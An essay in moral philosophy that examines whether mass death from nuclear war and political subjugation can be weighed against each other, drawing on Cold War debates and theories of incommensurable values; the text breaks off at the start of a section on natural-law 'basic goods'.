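# Can mass death and political subjugation be weighed against each other? Incommensurable values and catastrophic risk

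## Nuclear war or subjugation: the comparison and the values in it

In moral philosophy, two values are incommensurable when they have no common measure. Philosophers disagree about how often this happens and what follows when it does. Comparing mass death with political subjugation is one of the hardest cases. The comparison became a practical question during the Cold War, when many people in the West believed their governments could lower the risk of one only by raising the risk of the other. If life and liberty have no common measure, perhaps nobody can say which outcome would be worse. That would undermine any argument that relies on such a judgement to defend or criticise a policy.

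In *Radical Thoughts on Nuclear Deterrence*, a lecture from about 1982, the American Catholic philosopher Germain Grisez argued that the United States should dismantle its nuclear weapons, though he expected the Soviet Union to dominate the world if it did. Listeners could easily have thought he considered Soviet rule a lesser evil than nuclear war, a view known by the slogan "better red than dead". Grisez denied holding that view because "there is no common scale on which to weigh being red against being dead". He had two further reasons. He thought Soviet domination would be a frightful evil that some people ought to be ready to die to prevent. He also cared more about the evil Americans were willing to do than the evil they might suffer, since the nuclear threat included an intention to kill millions of innocent people, which he thought wrong whatever the consequences. The claim about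 the scale is independent of the other two, and someone could accept or reject it whatever they thought of the nuclear threat.

### The choice as Cold War writers saw it

Nuclear deterrence was the policy of preventing an attack by threatening to answer it with nuclear weapons. In *The Logic of Deterrence*, the British philosopher Anthony Kenny (1985) described its purpose as giving an enemy a reason not to attack, namely the expectation of unbearable retaliation. In Grisez's summary, the United States threatened damage on the order of twenty million Soviet deaths, or the loss of a quarter of the Soviet population and half of the country's industry.

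Nuclear deterrence carried a standing risk of the war it was meant to prevent, through an accident, a misread signal or a crisis that ran out of control. Unilateral disarmament might lower that risk, but it would leave the other side free to make demands that nobody could refuse. Grisez (1982), in *If the Present United States Nuclear Deterrent Is Evil*, took it as common ground that both keeping the deterrent and abandoning it were risky. Choosing a defence policy therefore looked like trading the risk of nuclear war against the risk of Soviet rule.

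The German philosopher Karl Jaspers had compared the two dangers a generation earlier. He gave a radio talk on the atomic bomb in 1956, published it as a pamphlet in 1957 and followed it with a large book in 1958 (Andrén 2019, *Karl Jaspers on the Atomic Bomb and Responsibility*). Jaspers had lived under totalitarian rule in Nazi Germany, and the Nazis had already marked him and his wife for a concentration camp when the American army captured Heidelberg in 1945. TIME's review of his book (*Books*, 1961) quotes him on the bomb and totalitarianism: "By one, we lose life; by the other, a life that is worth living."

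Bousquet (2024), in *Nuclear existentialism*, reads Jaspers as weighing the two dangers equally and refusing to accept surrender in order to get rid of the bomb. Jaspers thought that people may risk life, even all life, for the sake of a life worth living, and that without freedom only a biological remnant of a human life is left. "Equally" is ambiguous. Jaspers may have judged the two outcomes equally bad, which would be a kind of measurement, or he may only have refused to let anyone accept one danger to escape the other. The second reading fits better with his insistence that neither outcome was certain. He argued that one bomb need not lead to all the others, and that a humanity blackmailed into slavery might still recover its freedom by some roundabout route. Bouvier (2024), in *Peur de la bombe atomique ou peur des Enfers*, adds that for Jaspers the two threats could reinforce or offset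 each other, which makes them even harder to treat separately.

In 1958 Bertrand Russell, the British philosopher and a founder of the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, debated the question with the American philosopher Sidney Hook in the *New Leader*, an anti-communist magazine in New York. Hook began the debate on 7 April with "Foreign Policy for Survival" (Russell Archives, 2004). According to the Russell Archives' listing, the July issue carried Russell's "Freedom to Survive" and Hook's "Bertrand Russell Retreats".

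Russell held that if the only alternatives left were Communist domination and human extinction, domination was the lesser evil. Christianity Today (1958) criticised this view as a drift towards "an all-time low for moral expediency". Russell wrote years later in *The Autobiography of Bertrand Russell* that Hook thought Russian rule of the world so dreadful that it would be better for the human race to cease to exist. Russell answered that nobody knows the future, and that as long as people survive it may turn out far better than the past. His example was the Mongol empire, horrible under Genghis Khan and admirable under Kublai Khan only a generation later. He admitted that Hook could have given plenty of contrary examples, that no definite decision was possible, and that his own appeal to hope was "not a logical argument".

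Russell's other reply concerns who may decide, and does not depend on how the future turns out. In a passage of his *Common Sense and Nuclear Warfare* that The Harvard Crimson quotes, he conceded that abstract argument can hardly refute someone who prefers no world to a Communist one, or to a capitalist one. But he thought such a person should ask what right they have to impose that preference on everyone else by killing them. This objection would hold even if the preference were correct.

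Hook's position in *The Cold War and the West* (1962) differed somewhat from the extreme one that Russell had attributed to him a few years earlier. Hook thought it false that nuclear war would probably destroy mankind, and was convinced that there would be no such war if the West was prepared to defend itself with nuclear weapons. He also called it absurd to limit the alternatives to war and surrender, since the balance of terror was a third. He warned that if the West disarmed alone, it might end up "both Red and Dead", because a nuclear-armed Communist China might not keep the peace with Moscow. Much of his disagreement with Russell was therefore about probabilities. On values, Hook rejected the doctrine that survival is better than non-existence whatever moral sacrifices it requires. He imagined those who died resisting Hitler asking why they had been expected to fight evils that others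 now found tolerable.

Hook also argued that his opponents gave freedom no weight. He pointed out that people who thought nothing worth a nuclear war would say the same however free the West became, and would refuse to fight Stalin as readily as they refused to fight Khrushchev. But his conclusion does not follow, because a person may care a great deal about freedom and still think that an all-out nuclear war would be a greater loss than even the largest possible loss of freedom. Such a person would give the same answer however much freedom was at stake.

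These writers also meant different things by "dead". Russell meant the end of the human race. Kenny wrote about wars that would kill tens of millions and leave most of humanity alive. An individual who says "better dead than red" may mean only their own death. A person can prefer their own death to life under an occupier and still think it monstrous to cause the deaths of a million others who would rather live.

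### Values and outcomes

Some of these arguments are consequentialist. They assume that an act or policy is right if its outcome, or expected outcome, is at least as good as that of any alternative. The expected outcome depends on everything that might happen and how likely each possibility is, so a consequentialist comparing two defence policies needs the probabilities and some idea of how bad the possible disasters are.

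Suppose, with invented figures, that keeping the deterrent carries a 3 per cent chance of nuclear war and a 2 per cent chance of subjugation, while giving it up changes these to 1 per cent and 10 per cent. If *w* is the badness of the war and *s* the badness of subjugation, disarmament has the better expected outcome when 0.01*w* + 0.10*s* is less than 0.03*w* + 0.02*s*, which means *w* must be more than four times *s*. To compare the policies this way, we would need to know not just that the war would be worse but whether it would be more than four times as bad, and Grisez thought nobody could have this kind of figure.

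His denial counts against both the defender of deterrence who argues that Soviet domination would be worse than the risk of war and the advocate of disarmament who argues that war would be worse than domination. Grisez complained that people who call the deterrent "the lesser evil" choose it first and apply the label afterward. His reasons come from a theory of natural law that he developed with John Finnis and Joseph Boyle.

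The slogan confuses values with outcomes. Liberty is a value, while foreign occupation is an outcome in which people lose much of their liberty and some usually lose their lives. Nuclear war would also destroy more than one value, since the survivors would probably live under emergency rule, if any government remained. The two outcomes therefore overlap more than "red" and "dead" suggest. Grisez expected that a Soviet Union without an American rival would go to any length, including terribly destructive wars, to dominate China and other competitors, so his "red" outcome also includes a great many deaths.

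The distinction matters because people can sometimes rank two outcomes even when the values involved have no common unit. Daylight and quiet have no common unit, but a flat that is both darker and noisier than another is worse in both respects, so we can rank the two without an exchange rate. Ranking becomes difficult when one outcome is worse for life and the other is worse for liberty. Even to establish that, we need a way to judge the size of each loss separately, which is already hard for each of the three values that come up most often in this debate (life, liberty and fairness).

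### Life

Life looks the easiest of the three to measure, because deaths can at least be counted. Kenny cites Operation Square Leg, a British government exercise that simulated a Soviet attack. The planners assumed that five bombs hit targets around the edge of London, such as Heathrow, and that none fell on inner London. A published study estimated that five million people in the London area would die within two months. Kenny thought a Western attack limited to military and economic targets in the Soviet Union and its Warsaw Pact allies would probably kill tens of millions.

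Even a simple count of deaths requires several decisions. A period longer than two months would include later deaths from hunger, disease and radiation. Some people think the count should also record who did the killing. Kenny distinguishes the lives a nation takes from the lives it loses. He objects to using the total deaths of the Second World War, most of which Hitler's side caused, to set how many deaths it would be acceptable to inflict in a later war against tyranny.

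Counting years of life lost instead of deaths can also change which disaster ranks as worse. An attack might kill five million people with an average of forty years left to live, while a famine kills eight million, mostly old, with an average of ten. The famine would cause three million more deaths, but the attack would cause the loss of 120 million more years of life. Health economists often count years because they think a death at twenty takes more from its victim than a death at eighty. Critics object that this makes an old person's life matter less, and that people don't think about murder that way.

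A third possible count includes the descendants the dead would have had. If a war killed everybody, the loss would include all the generations that might have followed, and could be so large that the deaths themselves would barely affect the total. But whether this is a loss at all is one of the most disputed questions in ethics. The Canadian philosopher Jan Narveson argued in *Moral Problems of Population* (1973) that we should make people happy, but that creating happy people is morally neutral. On that view, the failure of future generations to exist neither wrongs nor harms anyone, and extinction is bad mainly for those who die in it. This large disagreement about what to count arises even before the losses from war are compared with the loss of liberty.

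Other philosophers are wary of counting lives at all. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant distinguished things that have a price, and can be replaced by an equivalent, from persons, who have dignity and no equivalent. In this sense each life is irreplaceable. Grisez held a similar view, which he traced to a friendship. He had cheered the bombing of Japan, and as a student in Chicago he met a man his own age from Nagasaki who had been out of town when the bomb fell. The man had returned to find no trace of his home, family, school or friends. No number of survivors elsewhere could have made up for that loss to him, and casualty figures for Nagasaki don't convey it.

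It is less clear how much follows from irreplaceability. The American philosopher John Taurek drew the strongest conclusion. In *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), he argued that losses to different people do not add up, because no single person suffers the combined loss. If he had a drug that could save either one stranger or five, he would toss a coin. If Taurek is right, the larger number of deaths does not by itself make a war that kills fifty million people worse than one that kills five million, and the attempt to measure loss of life fails at the first step.

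Most philosophers have resisted this. Frances Kamm replies that one stranger on each side makes a tie. If a second person joins one side and the rescuer still tosses a coin, she argues, that person's presence has made no difference to what happens, as though their life did not count. So one can hold both that no life can replace another and that more deaths are worse than fewer. But if persons are irreplaceable, a death is not merely the loss of a quantity of something that a gain elsewhere could make up for.

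### Liberty

Political philosophers disagree about what liberty is. The older view, which Isaiah Berlin called negative liberty in *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958), is that people are free to the extent that others do not interfere with what they might do. On this view, prisons, censors and secret police reduce freedom, and so do speed limits and taxes, though by less.

The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit, in *Republicanism* (1997), objected that this overlooks the slave of a kindly master. The master never interferes, so the slave is free by the test of non-interference, yet he has to live with the fact that the master could interfere whenever he liked. Pettit instead defines freedom as non-domination. People are dominated when they are subject to a power that can interfere in their lives at will and that they cannot hold to account, and they are free to the extent that nobody holds such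 a power over them. Interference and domination can therefore each occur without the other. A tax that voters control is interference without domination. A satellite state whose patron mostly leaves it alone is dominated with little interference. Hungary in the 1970s was close to this, since daily life there was looser than in most of the Soviet bloc, but the Soviet army had crushed one Hungarian government in 1956 and everybody knew that it could crush another.

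The choice between these definitions can change how bad a given form of Soviet rule looks. A mild occupation takes away little liberty if liberty means non-interference, but even the mildest takes away a great deal if liberty means non-domination, because the occupier answers to nobody in the country.

In *A Measure of Freedom* (1999), the British philosopher Ian Carter proposes a way to measure freedom as non-interference. He considers a person unfree to do something when other people make it impossible for them to do it. He counts sets of actions that a person could perform together, rather than single actions, because a government can leave each action open and still close off combinations of them. He weights each set by the probability that nobody will prevent it, then divides the total by the number of sets, open and closed.

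For example, suppose a woman can choose whether to attend a political meeting in the morning and whether to travel abroad in the afternoon, which gives four possible days. If the police confiscate the passport of everyone who attends, she can still do either one but not both. Three of the four days remain open, so her freedom over this small range is 3/4. If the police confiscate only half of the attendees' passports, she has a one-half chance of being able to do both, and her freedom rises to 3.5/4, or 0.875.

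Carter and the legal philosopher Matthew Kramer have used this approach to argue against Pettit. They say that a kindly master's slave is less free than he looks, even if freedom is only non-interference, because there is always some chance that the master will interfere. Pettit answers that the slave could lower that chance by flattery, and that nobody becomes free by flattering well. They reply that a slave who must flatter to be left alone can no longer both speak his mind and be left alone, and that losing this combination makes him less free by Carter's measure. This narrows the disagreement, but if a master were certain never to interfere whatever the slave did, the slave would not be unfree by Carter's measure, while Pettit would still consider him just as dominated.

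The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor raised a further problem with counting in *What's Wrong with Negative Liberty* (1979), where he compared Communist Albania with London. Albania had abolished religious practice but had very few traffic lights, while Londoners could worship as they pleased but had to stop at red lights many times a day. If we only add up restrictions, the Albanians might come out freer. Taylor thought this absurd, because freedom to worship matters more than freedom to cross a junction without stopping. Carter can reply that a state which suppresses a religion has to prevent an enormous range of combinations of actions, and that the amount of freedom people have is separate from the value of their options. Both points are fair, but someone who wants to know how bad it would be to live under such a state also needs to know the value of those options, which the count does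 not measure.

Nobody has carried out Carter's count for a whole country. The commonly used indices rely on expert scores. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates countries every year, awards up to 40 points for political rights and up to 60 for civil liberties. This split sets an exchange rate between, for example, voting and speaking, and a different split would rank some countries differently.

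### Fairness

Grisez remarked, almost in passing, that all the West could still say for itself was that it cared somewhat more about individual liberty, and that this was "arguably" balanced by the Communist countries' claim to care somewhat more about social justice. Talk of balancing is odd in a lecture where Grisez denies that there is a scale, and it may only be a loose phrase. But it raises the question of what liberty is being weighed against.

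In his 1990 paper *Fairness*, the British philosopher John Broome distinguishes claims from other reasons for giving a person a good. A person has a claim to a good when others owe it to her. Suppose a hospital has one dose of a medicine and two patients who need it equally. Both have a claim to it. If one is a surgeon who would go on to save many lives, that is a reason to treat her, but it does not make her claim stronger. For Broome, fairness concerns only claims and requires satisfying them in proportion to their strength. When the good can't be divided, a lottery gives each equal claimant an equal chance of getting it, which is a partial substitute for the good itself.

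Broome's account of fairness is strictly comparative. If nobody gets the medicine, the two equal claims fare equally, so there is waste but no unfairness. Similarly, a war that killed every human being would leave every claim to life equally unsatisfied, and would be perfectly fair as far as those claims go. A dictatorship in which party officials shop in special stores while everyone else queues would be unfair for as long as it lasted. The comparison shows that fairness cannot be the only thing that matters, and Broome does not claim that it is.

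A war that kills only some people is different, because many of the dead would be people already living under the subjugation it was supposed to prevent. Kenny counts Poles and Czechs among the likely dead in an attack on the Warsaw Pact, and Grisez describes the Soviet peoples as oppressed, with less part in their leaders' actions than Americans have in the actions of their own.

The verdict on subjugation depends on whose claims are counted. Grisez predicted that Soviet managers would exploit the United States to the limit to supply poorer parts of the world. To Americans, that would be plunder. But if people in those poorer countries have strong claims to food and medicine that now go unmet, some of the transfer might mean that claims were met more nearly in proportion to their strength, even if the method were brutal.

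Even if all the claims are agreed, degrees of unfairness are hard to measure. Suppose Anna and Ben both have claims to nine units of some good, and Anna's claim is twice as strong as Ben's. The fair division gives Anna six and Ben three. One unfair division gives Anna five and Ben four, and another gives Anna seven and Ben two. Dividing each share by the strength of the claim gives 2.5 for Anna and 4 for Ben in the first case, and 3.5 and 2 in the second. The gap is 1.5 in both cases, so by that measure the divisions are equally unfair. By ratio, the person who does worse gets about 63 per cent of the other's satisfaction in the first case and 57 per cent in the second, so the second is less fair. Broome's principle identifies the fair division but does not settle which measure to use for unfair ones. With millions of people, we must also ask whether one person's gross mistreatment is worse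 than a slight injustice to each of a thousand others.

### From puppet government to slave state

"Subjugation" covers an even wider range of outcomes than "nuclear war". Grisez expected the Soviet Union to reduce the United States and other nations first to puppet governments and then to administrative regions, probably using very brutal methods for many years. A country under a puppet government may keep its own courts, schools and language and lose only the freedom to oppose its patron, while an administrative region no longer has a state of its own. A slave state is worse still, because its rulers can use people's labour and take their lives as they like. Hook had something close to this in mind when he wrote that Soviet concentration camps were hardly better than Nazi ones for the millions who died there.

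Kenny's example comes from the milder part of this range. Kenny wrote that the inhabitants of Warsaw already suffered what the British would have to suffer if they gave in to Russian blackmail. He asked whether anyone could believe that, in the worst days of martial law, the Poles had wanted the West to end their misery with a nuclear bomb on the centre of Warsaw. The only plausible answer is no, but this settles the comparison only for Poland in the early 1980s, a country with a strong Church, a large underground opposition and a free Western Europe within radio range.

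Hook had already argued that a world without rivals to Moscow would be different, because resistance movements under Hitler could draw on the existence of countries that were still free or at war with him. A government with a monopoly of nuclear weapons could order a town to hand over its entire resistance or be destroyed immediately, and the argument for surrendering to save lives would apply again, this time to the resisters.

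People who agree on the facts of an occupation may still disagree widely about how much is lost. Grisez expected Soviet rule to be brutal and exploitative, but he thought the conditions for friendship, marriage, the pursuit of truth and holiness might be no worse under it than in the West of his day. Jaspers thought a life without political freedom was hardly a human life.

The comparison also depends on how long subjugation lasts. The Polish government ended martial law in 1983, and in 1989 it lost a partly free election and gave up power without a war. An occupation that lasts eight years may look the same on the day the troops arrive as one that lasts eight centuries, and neither Russell nor Hook could have known in 1958 how long the subjugation they were arguing about would last.

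## What "incommensurable" can mean

Russell and Hook disagreed partly because neither knew how long Soviet rule would last or how many people a war would kill. Grisez's claim about the scale would stand even if both men had known everything about the future. To see what the claim could mean, suppose a federation of 300 million people faces either a war or an occupation, and everyone knows exactly how each would go. In the war, nuclear weapons kill 50 million people within a few months, and the survivors live under emergency rule for ten years before they get their courts and elections back. In the occupation, a foreign power governs all 300 million through puppet ministers for fifty years, kills 10,000 dissidents and then leaves.

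Someone who calls mass death and political subjugation incommensurable could mean several things, because philosophers have never agreed on how to use the word. Ruth Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, would reserve it for values that lack a common unit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* reserves it for cases where neither of two things is better and they are not equally good, and Mark Reiff uses it in the same way. Andersson and Herlitz, in the 2022 collection *Value Incommensurability*, extend it to hard comparisons of every kind. The disagreement matters because these claims have different consequences, and an argument for one can easily be mistaken for an argument for another.

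### Worse in what respect?

A stick can be greater than a billiard ball only in some respect, such as length or weight. Chang, in *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability*, argues that "better" and "worse" work the same way. Every comparison of value needs a covering consideration, which is the respect in which the two things are compared, and so does every claim that a comparison fails.

Which outcome is worse depends on the covering consideration. For survival, the war is far worse, because it kills 50 million people and the occupation kills 10,000. For liberty, the occupation is worse. If the population stays steady, 300 million people lose fifty years of self-government each, or 15 billion person-years, while the 250 million survivors of the war lose ten years each, or 2.5 billion. If we also count the free years that the dead would have lived, at forty years each, the war's total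 rises to 4.5 billion, which is still less than a third of the occupation's. Hardly anyone would dispute either result, but people do disagree when the covering consideration is broad enough to include both losses, such as "good for those affected" or "good overall".

Some philosophers think "good overall" needs no further explanation. Chang compares their view to believing in a great book in the heavens that lists all the values in order of importance, and she doubts that such a list exists. Whether accomplishment matters more than pleasure, for instance, depends on what makes a life go well, and a pleasure-seeker and an ambitious scientist disagree about that. If she is right, Jaspers and Grisez may have been answering different questions. Jaspers asked what was left of a human life without political freedom, while Grisez asked whether people could still have friendship, marriage and holiness.

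A comparison can also fail because the covering consideration does not apply. The number four and the colour blue cannot be compared for taste, since neither is the kind of thing that has a taste. Chang calls this noncomparability. A lamp is different, because it could be tasty but happens not to be. War and occupation both harm people, so they are not noncomparable with respect to harm. We would get a noncomparable pair in this debate only by mixing up values and outcomes, for example by asking whether liberty or nuclear war causes more casualties. Such questions never come up in a real choice, so this kind of failure has little practical importance.

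### Ranking without a unit

The idea of incommensurability comes from Greek geometry. The Pythagoreans discovered that no unit, however small, fits a whole number of times into both the side and the diagonal of a square. But anyone can see that the diagonal is longer. Chang points out that the two lengths do share a scale, because the real numbers include both. Even so, the example illustrates that people can rank two things without finding a unit that measures both.

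Two values have no common unit when no cardinal scale measures both. A cardinal scale expresses differences as amounts. Some, such as a yardstick, have a true zero, so a two-foot stick is twice as long as a one-foot stick. Others, such as the Fahrenheit scale, have no true zero, so 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, though a rise of 20 degrees is twice a rise of 10.

We can test for a common unit by asking how many times larger the loss from peace to war is than the loss from peace to occupation. If no number is correct, the two losses have no common unit. There may still be a range of reasonable numbers, which Chang describes as an imprecise unit. She also distinguishes a weak claim, that no single unit measures every value, from a strong one, that no two values share a unit. The weak claim would not be enough for Grisez, because life and liberty might share a unit even if some other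 pair of values did not.

Someone who thinks there is no common unit can still say that the war is worse. Chang's example in *Hard Choices* is that a lifetime's achievement adds more to a person's well-being than a slice of apple pie does, although no unit measures both contributions.

### When neither outcome seems worse

Suppose someone has thought hard about the war and the occupation and still can't say that either is worse. The three ordinary verdicts are that the war is worse, that the occupation is worse, and that they are equally bad. In *The Possibility of Parity*, Chang (2002) sorts philosophers by what they say about such verdicts in hard cases.

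Some think that one of the verdicts is true but we do not know which. If so, a perfectly informed judge with faultless moral understanding could rank the outcomes. Since the example fixes all the facts, we would have to be missing moral knowledge. Chang objects that ignorance cannot explain every hard comparison. People are the authority on whether lemon sorbet or apple pie tastes better to them right now, and they may still find that neither tastes better. But nobody has that authority about how bad millions of deaths are for other people, so ignorance is harder to rule out here than with desserts.

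Others think the problem is indeterminacy. "Worse", like "bald", has borderline cases, in which it is neither true nor false that one outcome is worse. The philosopher John Broome defends this view in Andersson and Herlitz's collection. He compares a reddish orange with a range of colours running from pure red to bluish purple. The colours at one end are clearly redder than the orange and those at the other end clearly are not, but for some in between there is no definite answer. Broome treats a vague word as having many possible precise meanings, and counts a sentence as definitely true if it is true on all of them.

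Suppose the reasonable precise meanings of "worse" differ on how many people the war must kill to be worse than the occupation. The most demanding meaning requires more than 80 million deaths, and the least demanding requires more than 20 million. If the war kills 50 million, "the war is worse" is true on some of these meanings and false on others. But every precise meaning ranks the two outcomes, so it is definitely true that one is worse or they are equally bad, even though it is not definitely true which.

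That sentence is false if the outcomes are unranked, meaning that neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. People often find it easiest to reject equality, because if the outcomes were exactly equal, sparing one of the 50 million victims would make the war the lesser evil.

Unranked outcomes are not necessarily incomparable. On Chang's definition, two things are incomparable in a given respect when no positive value relation holds between them. A positive relation is a way in which two things do stand to each other, such as "better than", so "not worse than" does not count. She imagines someone who recognises only "better" and "worse", and who therefore declares two identical bowls of ice cream incomparable, overlooking the possibility that they are equally good. Chang thinks most philosophers have made a similar mistake by overlooking a fourth relation, parity. Two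 things are on a par when they are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equally good. Her example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo.

In Andersson and Herlitz's book, the economist Mozaffar Qizilbash suggests a test for telling parity from incomparability in a particular case. On the looser of his two versions, two outcomes are on a par if a slight change in one may not settle which is better but some larger change would, and they are incomparable if no change would. By that standard, the war and the occupation cannot be incomparable, because a war that killed only 5,000 people would be better than the occupation for both life and liberty. The same goes for nearly any pair of real disasters, because nearly every occupation kills somebody. Chang's definition is less demanding. It allows the small war to be comparable with the occupation while the large one is not,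 so she needs a separate argument to rule this out.

The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz defines parity through preferences, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. One thing is better than another if reason requires us to prefer it, and two things are on a par if reason permits us to prefer either. If the war and the occupation are on a par in this sense, Russell and Hook could have agreed on every fact, preferred opposite outcomes, and both been reasonable.

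Derek Parfit called a similar idea imprecise equality. In *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?* (2016), he defines two things as imprecisely equally good if neither is better, but a third thing could be better or worse than one of them without being better or worse than the other. He insisted that this imprecision is not due to vague concepts and would remain if we knew all the facts. For example, he wrote that five minutes of ecstasy could not be precisely 7.6 times better than ten hours of amusement.

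If the two disasters are imprecisely equal, the war with 50 million deaths may be not worse than the occupation, and the occupation may be not worse than an otherwise identical war with 49 million deaths. Yet the larger war is plainly worse than the smaller one. Parfit concluded that "not worse than", unlike "taller than", is not transitive. So anyone who defends a policy as a series of steps, none of them for the worse, may end up with a worse outcome than the one they started from.

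As Chang reads him, Parfit kept the three ordinary relations but allowed each to be rough as well as precise, whereas she adds a fourth relation, parity, that is not a rough version of any other. In *Parity, Imprecise Comparability, and the Repugnant Conclusion*, Chang contrasts both ideas with a standard view on which units can always measure differences between cardinally ranked things and the three relations cover every ranking. Applied to the war and the occupation, both ideas imply that neither is worse and that they are not precisely equal.

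### Absolute priority and thresholds

People also call values incommensurable when they think one has absolute priority over the other, meaning that any amount of the first, however small, outranks any amount of the second, however large. The philosopher James Griffin called this "trumping" in *Well-Being* (1986). If life had absolute priority over liberty, one death would be worse than the enslavement of a continent for a thousand years. If liberty had priority instead, a single night of wrongful detention would be worse than the war.

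Both conclusions are hard to believe, and in ordinary life priority rarely seems this strict, even between human life and trivial goods. Chang describes an emergency doctor who could save more lives by working twenty hours a day instead of sixteen, but spends some of those four hours on good meals. We do not think the doctor has misjudged the value of life.

Griffin also described a weaker relation, discontinuity, that is easier to defend. In one form, enough of one value outranks any amount of another. Someone who thinks an all-out nuclear war would be a greater loss than the largest possible loss of freedom holds a view of this form, but may still think a country's freedom is worth a few deaths. In the other form, once people have enough of one value, any amount of a second outranks any further amount of the first. An example is the view that a people with free elections, courts and newspapers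 should not give up any lives to become freer still.

Discontinuity makes it hard to say where the threshold lies. As Qizilbash recounts, Griffin imagined fifty years of life with the best paintings of Rembrandt, Vermeer and de Hooch. Fifty-five years with only the rest of the Dutch school might be better, sixty years with lesser pictures better still, and so on down to a very long life with nothing but kitsch. A similar series runs from the war to the occupation. It might start with 50 million people killed outright, go on to 60 million worked to death over a few years, then to a larger number held in camps for life, and end with billions of people governed for centuries by puppet ministers. If each step is for the worse, the last outcome is worse than the war, and there is no discontinuity. Defenders of discontinuity therefore have to say that some step is not for the worse. Qizilbash thinks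 the boundary is vague, like the one between a heap of sand and a few grains. Parfit appealed to zones in which neighbouring outcomes are imprecisely equal.

Priority does not always exclude a common unit. Suppose the first year of an occupation has a badness of 1/2, the second adds 1/4, the third adds 1/8, and so on, so that the total never reaches 1. If the war has a badness of 2, it is worse than an occupation of any length, and one scale measures both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accordingly treats trumping and discontinuity as compatible with cardinal measurement. But this scale implies that the fiftieth year of occupation hardly matters, which is strange. If every year is equally bad, the total eventually exceeds any number we assign to the war. Parfit concluded that ordinary numbers cannot represent this kind of priority when the lesser value does not diminish, but he did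 not think this refuted the priority itself.

### Berlin and the step from many values

Value pluralism is the view that there are many basic values and that they do not all reduce to one. Isaiah Berlin, its best-known defender, held that liberty can conflict with equality, and justice with mercy, even when both values are correctly understood. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Isaiah Berlin* interprets his talk of incommensurability as the claim that no "common currency" fixes the relative importance of two values in the abstract. On this interpretation, he also rejected any rule that gives one value absolute priority over another, though some other writers count such priority as a form of incommensurability.

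Pluralism does not entail any of the failures of comparison described so far, or even that values lack a common unit. A pluralist could hold that life and liberty both matter for their own sake and that losing one year of life is always exactly as bad as losing ten years of liberty. This exchange rate may be implausible, but neither value would reduce to the other.

Particular outcomes can be ranked even when the values at stake have no common unit. Chang supposes, for example, that justice and mercy have no common unit. A state's policy of proportionate punishment still does more for its legitimacy than a traffic warden's merciful decision not to write a parking ticket. A large example of one value and a trivial example of another are usually easy to rank. Killing 50 million people is worse than censoring a newspaper for a week, as most pluralists would agree.

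Parfit (1991), in *Isaiah Berlin*, criticized the political philosopher John Gray for reading Berlin's incommensurable values as values that cannot be compared. Parfit replied that we can compare things without a precise scale. For example, we can say that great figures from different traditions are in the same league and far above lesser ones. Berlin's practical advice supports Parfit's reading. Berlin wrote that "The first public obligation is to avoid extremes of suffering", and thought that people could balance claims and reach compromises in particular situations. He could hardly have given this advice if he thought nobody could ever rank outcomes involving different values.

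Berlin also called values incommensurable when they could not all be fully realised together. During the Cold War, safety from nuclear war and safety from Soviet rule seemed to conflict in this way. Such a conflict forces people to compare the two dangers, but it does not show that the comparison will fail.

Irreplaceable losses, like those of Grisez's friend from Nagasaki, also cause confusion. Griffin thought people often take irreplaceability as evidence of incommensurability when the alternatives are in fact comparable.

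Comparisons can also fail when only one value is involved. Parfit thought there was no precise truth about which of two painful ordeals was worse if one was much longer and the other much more intense. Similarly, people who care only about liberty may be unable to rank a country with free elections and a censored press against one with a free press and no elections.

Andersson and Herlitz still think that, once we accept that there are many values, the burden of proof lies with those who say every pair of options has a ranking. That seems fair for close cases, but it gives no reason to doubt the rankings in easy cases, and it doesn't show whether comparing a given war with a given occupation is a close case.

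### What consequentialists would lose

These claims threaten consequentialism to very different degrees. If a ranking exists but we do not know it, consequentialism may be hard to apply, but it can still be true.

If there is a ranking but no unit, consequentialists can still say which outcome is best but can't calculate expected values. Suppose everyone agrees that peace is best, subjugation worse and war worst. The numbers 0, −1 and −2 represent this order, and so do 0, −1 and −10. With the invented risks given earlier, disarmament has the better expected outcome only if war is more than four times as bad as subjugation. Keeping the deterrent is therefore better on the first set of numbers and disarmament is better on the second, and the ranking gives no reason to prefer either set. A scale with a unit but no true zero would be enough for the calculation, which depends only on how far each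 disaster falls below peace.

Chang thinks this loss has limited importance, because no plausible ethical theory depends on a common unit. She may be right about choices between outcomes that are certain. But Cold War governments were choosing between risks, and nearly every policy carried some risk of both disasters. Knowing which disaster is worse, but not by how much, settles only the easier cases, such as when one policy makes both less likely.

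Absolute priority is itself a way of ranking outcomes. A consequentialist who believed that life had absolute priority over liberty would conclude that the war was worse. So people who call life and liberty incommensurable because life always comes first cannot also say that nobody can judge which outcome is worse. The same applies to discontinuity whenever the loss of life is above the threshold.

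All three ordinary verdicts are false only if the outcomes are unranked. Neither outcome is then at least as good as the other, so on the usual consequentialist test neither choice would be right. The economist Amartya Sen proposed a weaker test, on which a choice is justified if no alternative is better. Andersson and Herlitz illustrate it with a pear that is better than an orange, and an apple that is unranked against both. Sen's test allows the apple and the pear but excludes the orange. If the war and the occupation were the only options, it would allow either, and consequentialists on one side could not show that the other side was wrong. Chang rejects this test for incomparable options. She thinks nobody can be justified in choosing between them, but that a choice between options on a par can be justified. If the ranking is indeterminate, it may also be indeterminate which choice is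 right.

How much consequentialists would lose depends on how many pairs are unranked. Suppose the fifty-year occupation is unranked against wars that kill between 20 million and 80 million people, worse than smaller wars and better than larger ones. A consequentialist could still say that it would be wrong to prevent the occupation by starting a war that killed 200 million people. But if the occupation were unranked against every war that killed more than 10,000 people, consequentialists could hardly ever say whether saving a country's liberty justified the deaths. Grisez put no limit on the number of deaths in his remark about being red and being dead, so to defend it in full he would need to show something close to this second possibility. Examples in which the two losses seem evenly matched are not enough to establish it.

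## The natural-law argument that there is no common scale

Grisez, Finnis and Boyle argued from a theory of why people act, not from examples in which two losses seem evenly matched. On this theory there are several basic kinds of reason for acting, none better than another, and people can make real choices only because their options have no common measure. If so, nuclear war and Soviet rule are not a special case. Parents choosing between a leisurely breakfast and a church service on Thanksgiving morning, an example from Grisez's *Christian Moral Principles* (1983), also have no common scale for comparing their options.

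### The basic goods

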